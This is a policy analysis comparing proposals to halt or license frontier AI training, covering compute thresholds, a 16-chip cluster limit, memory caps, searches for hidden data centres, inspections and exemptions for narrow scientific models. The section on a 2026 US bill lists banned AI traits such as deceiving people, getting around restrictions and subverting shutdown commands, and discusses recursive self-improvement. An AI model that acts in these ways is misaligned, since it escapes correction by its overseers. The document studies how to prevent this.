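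Concealment also weakens the caps on the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They estimate that about a million chips have no traceable owner, enough for ten sites at Aguirre's upper limit. *A Narrow Path* proposes looking for such sites with satellites, aircraft and electricity records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Aguirre's plan has no comparable search, but it would track chips from production onwards and register their locations. Tracking would do more to prevent new hidden sites than to find existing ones.

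Within the licensed range, both plans would require an authority's advance approval for training and licences for developers or users. Both also include ways to shut chips down in an emergency. *A Narrow Path* would send inspectors to data centres and make companies that rent out computing identify their customers. Aguirre would use cryptographic proofs that let a developer show what it trained without revealing everything about the model. These proofs could protect trade secrets better than the inspections in the MIRI draft.

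The plans also differ on post-training. The MIRI draft caps it at 10^23 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* requires an "application licence" for changes that make a model more capable, whatever amount of compute they use. This would cover a low-compute technique that made a model much better at research, which a compute limit would miss. But applying the rule requires predicting which changes will increase capability, and developers often can't. Erben and colleagues observed that even safety training often makes a model more capable, so under a strict reading almost any post-training would need a licence.

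Speed caps also restrict inference, because they apply to any workload. Suppose a company serves its users from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. The MIRI draft sets no upper limit on the speed of a monitored data centre, so the company could continue. Under *A Narrow Path*, it would have to divide the work among at least ten sites or, if the cap applied to the whole company, shut down nine-tenths of its chips. *A Narrow Path* could therefore restrict the use of existing models more than the MIRI draft, even though its limit on training is a thousand times higher.

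### A bill that bans abilities

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Earlier that month, in an announcement from Sanders' office titled *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they said they wanted to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

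Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligence if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan that would destroy humanity or leave people powerless, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. There is a good case that today's leading models already fit that description. The bill's wording is stricter, but a court would still have to decide which tasks count and how many make up "most".

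The pause covers advanced AI, which the sponsors' summary of the bill defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, but the US bill would stop work as soon as it became law. Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, a president or Congress that was slow to staff the department could prolong it indefinitely.

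After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The 10^25 figure would then work more like the licence requirement in *A Narrow Path* than a prohibition.

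The bill also bans some systems below the level of superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as the libertarian magazine Reason explains in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and development. Others include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. The ban covers use inside a company as well as public release.

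A person who breaks the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the two call the "corporate death penalty." The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who ignored an obvious risk that a model had one of these traits could be guilty without intending the model to have it.

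Anyone could still train a model with less than 10^25 FLOP, as long as it had none of the banned traits. Casar said at the launch that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A model that reads X-rays or predicts protein shapes would probably remain legal.

Reason's main objection is that the bill would make today's leading models illegal. When they announced it, the sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could argue about whether a doubling is a "great" acceleration, but there is less doubt that these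 models automate research, since the sponsors said they can.

A developer could reply that current models automate research tasks, while the bill refers to the whole research process. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar distinction. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but thinks human researchers will remain essential for the work between those tasks. This distinction might help a company in court with the first trait, but it wouldn't help with hacking or deception.

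Reason therefore seems to be right about how far the bill reaches, but the sponsors may not consider this a mistake. They cited the abilities of current models as a reason for passing the law. Under their one-page summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing the banned ability. Casar's remark that the bill would not pause all AI does not answer Reason's objection, because it leaves open which leading models could stay in use.

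The ban on possession would also affect people who have never trained a model. Millions of people can download an open model, and if it had a banned capability, keeping a copy would apparently be illegal. Prosecutors would decide which owners to pursue, and someone who saved a model years earlier might not know that its capabilities had since been banned.

Reason also complains, more generally, that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Every compute limit does the same, since a developer who trains a model above 10^24 FLOP may have harmed nobody, so the complaint applies to precautionary bans in general. It will not persuade people who think the first serious accident could be irreversible.

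An important advantage of a ban by ability over a compute limit is that better training methods do not make it obsolete. If somebody learned to build a dangerous model with 10^23 FLOP, the bill would still apply, while the other three plans would allow the training run without a licence. The disadvantage of a ban by ability is that developers discover the ability only after creating it, and may miss it even then if the tests are poor. The bill combines the two kinds of limit. During the pause, its compute limit keeps people from training the largest new models, and its list of traits covers smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

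Narayanan would instead regulate fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. He argues that this is a more important target than superintelligence and easier to regulate than large amounts of compute. He would require enough points in the process where people could understand and direct it, but they would not have to take part in every task. Casar moved partly in this direction in November 2026, when he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

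A ban on closed-loop research would leave ordinary AI services alone and would avoid Reason's objection if Congress drafted it carefully. It would not be a halt, because people could still train models of any size as long as they took enough part in the work. Inspectors would also find it hard to check. They can count chips from outside a laboratory, but they would need to watch the staff at work to find out whether a researcher made a decision or just approved an AI system's.

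The bill applies only in the United States, although it directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. Developers in other countries could continue while American companies waited. But a domestic law is easier to enforce than a treaty, because American courts can demand a company's records and no rival government has to trust the result. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

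### Why the limits differ by a factor of a thousand

The table below sets the four plans beside the MIRI draft. Amounts are for a single training run unless otherwise stated.

| Proposal | Banned | Supervised | Free | Limit on chips or speed | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | From 10^22 FLOP up to the ban | Below 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Existing models stay in use |
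| Pause Button | Training above 10^25 FLOP | No separate band | Below 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s cited as a common trigger for scrutiny | Hardware may restrict which models people deploy |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training above 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 FLOP, and for changes that raise capability | Below 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s; ban above 10^19 | Lawful within the speed limits |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 FLOP | Below 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s; ban above 10^20 | Lawful within the speed limits |
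| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; systems with a precursor trait; work on systems of 10^25 FLOP or more during the pause | Charter for systems of 10^25 FLOP or more after the pause | Below 10^25 FLOP, if the system has no banned trait | None reported | Banned for systems with a precursor trait |

Much of the spread in limits comes from disagreement about whether the world should have better general-purpose models at all. MIRI does not know how much further progress would be safe, so it sets its limit below models that already exist. A licensing plan makes sense only if its drafters expect some models to be approved, and Miotti and Aguirre leave a hundredfold range in which a regulator could approve them. The sponsors of the US bill also expect work on advanced AI to resume eventually, under federal supervision.

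The proposals also use different evidence about where danger begins. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that leading companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. They also report that the compute used for the leading models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. If growth had continued at that rate after Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, the largest runs would reach roughly 1.5×10^27 FLOP at the start of 2027 and 3×10^28 by the end of 2028. Someone who accepted both estimates could reasonably choose 10^27 FLOP as a limit just below the danger thresholds.

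That calculation has a serious weakness, because it is based only on how large the biggest runs will be when danger arrives. With better methods, a developer could create the same danger with less compute. A cap of 10^27 might therefore keep companies from making the largest models of 2028 while allowing smaller ones that are just as capable. MIRI's lower limit gives more protection against this, but it also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in a little over six years 10^24 FLOP will achieve what 10^27 achieves now. If it falls sixtyfold a year, this will take about twenty months.

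The date of a proposal matters for the same reason. At the growth rate above, the largest runs would have reached 10^27 FLOP around September 2026. A cap at that level would have left companies room to grow when Miotti and Aguirre published their plans in 2025. If governments adopted it now, it would freeze the largest runs at about their present size. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is an ever smaller fraction of what companies use. Companies would have to give up more to comply with it now than when MIRI published it, even though it now offers less protection.

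The MIRI draft comes closest to a total halt in training, because it combines the lowest limit with a ban on research into better methods. The Pause Button would stop the largest companies from training at their usual scale, but a developer like DeepSeek could continue much as before. It has no research ban and its limit doesn't fall over time, so it would delay progress more than stop it.

The US bill is the strictest of the five for existing models, at least on Reason's reading. American companies might have to withdraw their best products but could still train new models with nearly ten times the compute that MIRI would allow. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* limit growth at or above the frontier of their day. But a regulator could refuse every licence application, and both plans would then stop training at 10^25 FLOP, the same level as the Pause Button.

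## The 16-chip limit on unmonitored hardware

Under the MIRI draft, any group of AI chips faster than 16 H100s (a "covered chip cluster") must be in a declared and monitored building. The limit is 15,824 trillion operations a second, based on the H100's 16-bit speed, and it applies to every kind of AI chip. MIRI added a memory limit in April 2026 because the limit on speed had left a gap.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers can carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if somebody has networked them to work on tasks together. Few internet connections outside data centres are that fast, so people don't create a cluster just by going online. According to Scher and colleagues, covered clusters include every supercomputer and any set of three H100 servers in one building. Each of these servers holds eight chips, so an owner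 can keep two without monitoring, but a third would exceed the 16-chip limit.

Newer hardware exceeds the limit with fewer chips. A standard server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips performs about 18,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a university or small company that bought one today would have a covered cluster.

### Why the limit is 16

Scher and colleagues chose the number partly to fit the draft's training limits. With 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 has a peak speed of about 1.98×10^15 operations a second. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them perform:

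16 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58×10^16 FLOP/s

Dividing the monitoring limit and then the prohibition limit by that speed gives the time a run would take to reach each:

10^22 ÷ (1.58×10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58×10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 730 days

Scher and colleagues describe their assumptions about speed as realistic but optimistic, so most owners would take longer.

Needing two years for a training run would be less of an obstacle during a halt than it is now. Commercial developers avoid runs that long because competitors with newer methods would overtake them, and a halt would remove most of that pressure. But with 2025 methods, an owner would have little reason to spend two years training a model with about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. The danger would come from someone who had a much better method and needed only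 the hardware to use it.

Price also influenced the choice. In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, and very few individuals owned that many. Nobody would exceed the limit by accident by owning a few old games consoles. A lower limit would affect more people. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because enforcing a lower limit looked even less feasible.

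They also say the limit might have to drop to eight chips. Eight H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. Yudkowsky and Soares use this lower number in their 2025 book. According to Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring. Transformer's *Book Review* gives the same figure and calls the book's policy demands draconian.

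On the book's companion website, in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat eight as a rough figure and note that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. They see little point in working out exactly how large a data centre can safely be. In their view, if the limit is too low, a few people will have trouble with interesting projects, while if it is too high, everyone will die. This argument supports a low limit but not eight in particular, since it would also favour four chips over eight and one over four. The reasons not to go lower are that a lower limit would cost more to enforce and affect more ordinary people.

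One online commenter thought the 16-chip limit was too strict. The largest training runs at the time used about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 1,980 years with 16-bit arithmetic, and none of those runs had caused a catastrophe. The commenter suggested allowing enough hardware to match the leading models after about 50 years of training. Assuming that training methods would become ten times as efficient, the commenter calculated a limit of 64 H100s.

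One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the training limit. The draft's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times lower than the commenter's starting point of 5×10^26. The drafter also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which would let 64 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. Someone who accepts the draft's ban would therefore have good reason to reject a 64-chip limit, though it would seem very cautious to anyone who thinks runs of 5×10^26 FLOP are safe.

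The commenter's allowance for better methods was probably too small. Another reply pointed out that methods had improved more than tenfold in the past 50 years. At the low estimate Scher and colleagues use, methods improve threefold each year, so a tenfold gain takes about two years.

A fixed chip limit becomes less effective as methods improve. With methods improving threefold a year, the technical body would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to one after two and a half, to keep restricting capability to the same level. The Director-General's emergency powers cover the chip limit too, but repeated cuts would soon extend it to ordinary computers. The limit of 16 therefore depends heavily on the draft's research ban.

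### Declaring the chips and moving them

Suppose a university department owns three H100 servers, or 24 chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, its government must list them in a register of covered clusters and submit the register to the Coalition Technical Body. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The government must update it at least every 90 days. The draft forbids owners from breaking up a cluster to avoid declaring it.

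The department's servers would probably have to move. Scher and colleagues want clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents brought together in a manageable number of larger sites, though data centres with more than 10,000 can stay where they are if inspectors can secure and monitor them. The university would still own its chips, and its researchers would use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. A hospital that trains models on patient records might find this harder, because it would have to send the records to a building it didn't control.

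The government must give 14 days' notice before the servers move. The technical body has to approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. The same procedure applies if the university later wants to give the servers to another institution. A broken chip stays on the register as though it still worked until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. The university may not sell the chip's parts without permission.

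Governments could make this easier by paying for storage, subsidising electricity or buying the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest also buying broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere. In the United States, the government could take chips from an unwilling owner through eminent domain, its power to seize private property for public use, but it would have to pay fair compensation.

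Moving so many small clusters is difficult, but inspectors can cover only a limited number of sites. The draft allows the technical body to order further consolidation if there are too many sites to monitor, and suggests that inspectors be able to reach each site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Existing chips also lack the security features that would let inspectors monitor them reliably from a distance. Scher and colleagues expect these features to take another two to five years to develop. They hope engineers could then fit them to existing chips within one or two years, after which small clusters might no longer need to be in special buildings.

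Most of the world's AI hardware would be quick to register, because a few companies own it. Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, about 92,000 times the limit, and could perform 10^24 FLOP in eleven minutes. Inspectors would need to reach sites like this first.

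An appendix to the draft would have states register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the remainder by the second year. This conflicts with the main text, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster. The appendix's deadline seems more realistic for a university with 24 chips, but two governments that don't trust each other would need to agree on which deadline applied.

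The schedule roughly follows the time a cluster would need for a banned run, which is 1.2 days for 10,000 H100s, 12 days for 1,000 and 117 days for 100. Each deadline therefore comes at about the time the smallest clusters in that group could finish such a run, which is too late for the larger ones. A cluster of 9,000 chips would have until day 10, although it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 31 hours.

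Nobody knows how many clusters the last two stages would involve. MIRI's forecast of the pace of registration assumes a few very large clusters and many small ones, in proportions fitted to a dataset of more than 500 systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the dataset, estimates that it covers 10% to 20% of all existing systems. It includes only systems that were at least 1% as fast as the leading system when they began operating. Since the leading systems now have more than 100,000 chips, a new one would need more than 1,000 to qualify. MIRI's figures for clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips are therefore mostly extrapolated from larger clusters.

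### Finding clusters that nobody declared

A register lists only what owners and governments enter, so other countries would want to know how large a cluster could be missing from it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what can be seen from outside for clusters of three sizes. The table combines their findings with the speed calculation above, and its last row is for a cluster at the 16-chip limit.

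| H100-equivalents | Power | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Compute in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1.2 days | 3.1×10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Air-cooled chillers | 12 days | 3.1×10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 117 days | 3.1×10^24 FLOP |
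| 16 | 0.016 MW | No estimate | No estimate | 2 years | 5×10^23 FLOP |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it produces so much heat for its size. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs 10 megawatts of cooling. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. An array of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice in a satellite image.

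The chillers at a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents don't stand out this way, because buildings with central chillers contain 19% of US commercial floor space. At a site of 100, the cooling equipment looks like the packaged air-conditioning units on 43% of US commercial buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

Electricity records have similar limits. Computers draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A utility can easily see a steady 10-megawatt load, but it could also belong to a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt cluster is one of millions of medium-sized customers, including cold stores and telephone exchanges. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as 16 average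 American homes.

The number of data centres indicates how much work a search would involve. Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from a 2023 industry survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who think their figure for sites above 10 megawatts is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. The counts include data centres of every kind. Inspectors could visit all the sites above 10 megawatts, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Visiting the 10,000 to 30,000 smaller data centres would be far harder, and the counts leave out any building that nobody has yet identified as a data centre.

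Public researchers have traced many more chips to an owner than to a building. Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, but the large sites it has mapped house only 15%. It attributes another 1.12 million chips to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller companies whose names are known. Epoch AI cautions in *AI Chip Owners* that nobody has a complete breakdown. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI has also said that many data centres below 100 megawatts get less public reporting and could add up to a significant amount of computing.

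Inspectors would also have to convert these figures before comparing them with the draft's limit. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's 8-bit speed, while the draft uses 16-bit speed. A chip that can't perform 8-bit arithmetic counts for half as much in Epoch AI's data as under the draft, so a cluster of older chips could be over the legal limit even if its public figure is below it.

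Koopmanschap and Barten are cautious in their claims. They rely on one open analysis for the 10,000 figure. They leave out consumer graphics cards, as well as legal, commercial and political obstacles that might stop inspectors before the technical ones do. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The four sites their satellite test missed are a small sample, ranging from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test provides no direct evidence about a site of 5 or 8 megawatts, so the size below which detection fails could be somewhat lower than 10 megawatts.

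In a year, a missed cluster of 100 H100s could perform about as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 took to train. A thousand H100s would need about 15 months to match the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and 10,000 would need about six weeks. Satellites are therefore most useful for finding the clusters that would do the most damage if inspectors missed them. Clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips are more worrying because they are hard to recognise from outside but could still train a model as large as the biggest of 2024. If methods kept improving during the halt, clusters of a few hundred chips could soon do the same.

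A larger cluster also leaves less time to intervene. If investigators had a tip about a 100-chip cluster, they could spend weeks checking it and still arrive before its run reached the banned level. With 10,000 chips, the run could be over the next day. To prevent such a run, inspectors would have to find the chips before it began, or the owner would have to believe that inspectors would eventually find out.

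### What records, informants and inspections can add

Tracking new chips is the most dependable remedy, because few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. The draft would put monitors at each stage from the chip factory to the finished server, and would halt production at any factory where monitors couldn't work. China has a growing supply chain of its own, but Scher and colleagues think monitors could cover it too.

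Members of the agreement could normally buy chips from one another once the technical body had recorded the sale. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a country with chips long after that country had left the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this tracking worked, governments would have to search for hidden clusters only once, at the start. The stock of unregistered chips would stop growing and would slowly wear out, so the weak detection of small sites would be a less serious problem. Kryć, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that new ways of spreading training over many sites could make detection harder, but they expect export controls on chips to remain effective.

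Existing chips are the difficulty, because sales records don't show where some of them ended up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

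Official statistics can show that chips have gone missing, but not where they went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An investigator could use the gap to decide which traders to question, but would need company records or witnesses to find the servers.

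An agreement might make many of these chips easier to find. Their owners had reason to hide them from American officials, but the Chinese government could order them to declare the chips and promise not to punish those who did. This would work only if China wanted an accurate count. The United States would also have to let companies keep chips they had obtained in violation of its laws, or at least not require companies to surrender the chips in order to declare them.

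Domestic authorities have much better tools than foreign ones for finding small clusters. They can require owners to report, demand sales records from distributors, question the technicians who install data centres and send the police to investigate. Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting as very useful at every size down to 16 chips. They rate supply records as very useful to domestic authorities down to 1,000 chips but only somewhat useful below that. These ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has tested them in a real search.

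But domestic enforcement does little to reassure a rival. If the Chinese police found every 24-chip cluster in the country, American officials would still have only China's word that the army had no 5,000-chip cluster. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical inspections could begin immediately, but inspectors must first know which building to inspect and then get access to it. American and Chinese inspectors could check samples of each other's sales records and interview some of the same technicians. This would make a large omission riskier, though inspectors could still miss a small one.

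People who know about an undeclared cluster could reveal some of what other checks miss. The draft protects employees, suppliers and officials who report one, along with their families. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would keep them silent and offers them asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but left the question open because governments might object to payments that looked like a reward for betraying their country.

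Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors at every size from 100,000 chips down to 16. This is probably too optimistic for the smallest clusters, because one person can look after 16 chips, while a site with 10,000 needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, any of whom might have doubts about the project. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly observe that information from people and documents becomes scarcer as sites employ fewer staff and attract less attention.

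A member country with credible information about a suspected site can request a challenge inspection, and the site's government must give foreign officials access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's order. During those hours, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, which is enough to check a few well-founded suspicions but far too few to search thousands of sites with a megawatt of power.

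A more serious weakness is that the Executive Council must agree unanimously to an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Blocking an inspection would arouse suspicion, and the other country might leave the agreement or act on its own. But if inspections are meant to settle doubts before they lead to a crisis, it would be better if the country under suspicion had no veto.

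In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI describes these powers more broadly, saying the United States and China could also carry out random inspections. The draft doesn't provide for random inspections, since it requires credible information and the approval of both governments. They would be a sensible addition for sites of 1,000 to 10,000 chips, where outside signs are weak and inspectors may never receive a tip.

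### Small clusters and the memory limit

The same MIRI publication reports a study that found clusters below the 16-chip limit could jointly exceed the ban's limit on training. The draft already prohibited this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but MIRI concluded that inspectors would have trouble enforcing this rule. It therefore extended the definition of a covered cluster to include any with more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the total for 16 H100s with 80 GB each.

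A chip has to hold the model, or part of it, while training it, so a limit on memory restricts the size of the model a small cluster can work on as well as how quickly it can work, which a limit on speed already controls. Speed and memory don't always rise together. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory (141 GB), so the original rule let people keep 16 H200s without monitoring, while the new one allows only nine.

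MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of training a model on the scale of the leading ones across small clusters, and would require about five times as many sites. More people would then know about the operation, and any of them might report it. MIRI now thinks it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends published results to scales nobody has tried, so the exact figures are uncertain, but needing more sites should still make discovery more likely.

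The memory limit also covers some clusters that pose very little danger. NVIDIA's older A100 chip has less than a third of the H100's speed, but one version has the same 80 GB of memory. The original rule let a university keep 50 of these without declaring them, and the limit is now 16. A university with 20 would have to register them and probably move them to another building, even though they would need about ten years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

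The wording could affect gamers too. MIRI describes the new limit as one on high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind used in data-centre chips, but the amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which might include the memory on an ordinary graphics card. On that reading, an internet café with 54 gaming computers, each with a 24 GB card, would exceed the limit with a total of 1,296 GB. Whether the limit covers the café would depend on the exact definition of an AI chip, which Scher and colleagues leave to an annex that nobody has written yet.

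## Narrow systems under a general limit

The MIRI draft's limits on operations, chips and memory apply regardless of what a model is for, so a hospital training a model to read X-rays would face the same thresholds as a company training a chatbot. Scher and colleagues leave it to the technical body to grant exceptions, which they call carve-outs, for narrow systems (those built for a limited kind of task).

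They admit that their agreement would deprive the world of some useful AI, and they expect the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially decades. It would be hard to ask people to give up progress in medical software for that long because of a danger from other models. Barnett also thinks that training in narrow, safe domains should continue, but points out that monitors would then have to verify that the chips ran only approved work.

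### How a carve-out would work

Under Article IV of the draft, carve-outs could cover self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can let a training run exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the technical body will approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these as specialised runs for purposes such as narrow safety or medical work. The United States or China could veto any of them.

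Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a cancer-screening model with 3×10^23 FLOP. A carve-out for medical imaging would create a presumption of approval, so the technical body would need a reason to refuse. But that presumption doesn't bind the American and Chinese inspectors, so the hospitals could get an exemption and still be unable to start.

The hospitals would also have to use methods on the technical body's whitelist. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, so they could invent a better network for reading scans and test it in small runs. To use it above 10^22 FLOP, they would have to wait for the technical body to add it to the list.

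The article lets carve-outs exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit but doesn't mention the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. This leaves a common case unclear, because many specialised systems start from a general model. Waymo, for example, built an experimental driving model called EMMA on top of Google's Gemini. Negotiators would need to decide whether a carve-out could raise the post-training limit too.

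If a limit had no exemptions, a developer who exceeded it could not use a harmless purpose as a defence. The draft assumes that unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to argue about intentions, but the same assumption would apply to a hospital that exceeded the limit because it miscounted its computing operations.

### Which narrow systems would need one

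Most narrow systems are small. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that AI products regulated as medical devices tend to be narrow and to use comparatively little compute. Some scientific models are much larger. The table places five systems against the draft's limits, as if somebody wanted to repeat the same training run after the agreement took effect. (The existing copies would stay lawful.)

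| System | Purpose | Training compute | Status without a carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts protein shapes | About 4×10^21 FLOP | Free |
| GraphCast (2023) | Forecasts weather | About 10^22 FLOP | At the monitoring limit |
| GAIA-1 (2023) | Generates driving video | About 2×10^22 FLOP | Supervised |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Models and designs proteins | 1.07×10^24 FLOP | Banned |
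| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | Models and designs DNA | About 2.2×10^24 FLOP | Banned |

EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed ESM3, published the ESM3 figure itself. The Evo 2 figure uses the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The other three come from the hardware that the developers reported, at an assumed 50% utilisation. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of its TPU v3 chips for about 11 days, which gives:

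128 × (6.15×10^13) × 0.5 × 950,000 seconds ≈ 3.7×10^21 FLOP

Even at full speed, AlphaFold 2's training would total 7.5×10^21 FLOP, clearly below the monitoring limit. GraphCast could be above or below it. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 32 TPU v4 chips for about four weeks, which comes to 4×10^21 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.3×10^22 at 60%. A weather service repeating the run would need an accurate count to know whether it had to ask permission.

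GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, generates realistic video for developing self-driving cars but does not drive them. Companies that operate such cars seldom publish how much computing they use for training, so GAIA-1's total is at best a rough guide to that industry.

ESM3 exceeds the ban's threshold by only 7%, well within the 30% error that European regulators accept in compute estimates. Its developers could probably have stayed under the threshold by making a slightly smaller model. Evo 2 also comes in a 7-billion-parameter version, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train and would need approval but not be banned. The draft would therefore let biologists train useful models, but not repeat the largest ones of 2024 and 2025. They could update the large Evo 2 within the post-training limit by training it on about 420 billion more DNA letters, less than a twentieth of the number used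 in its original training.

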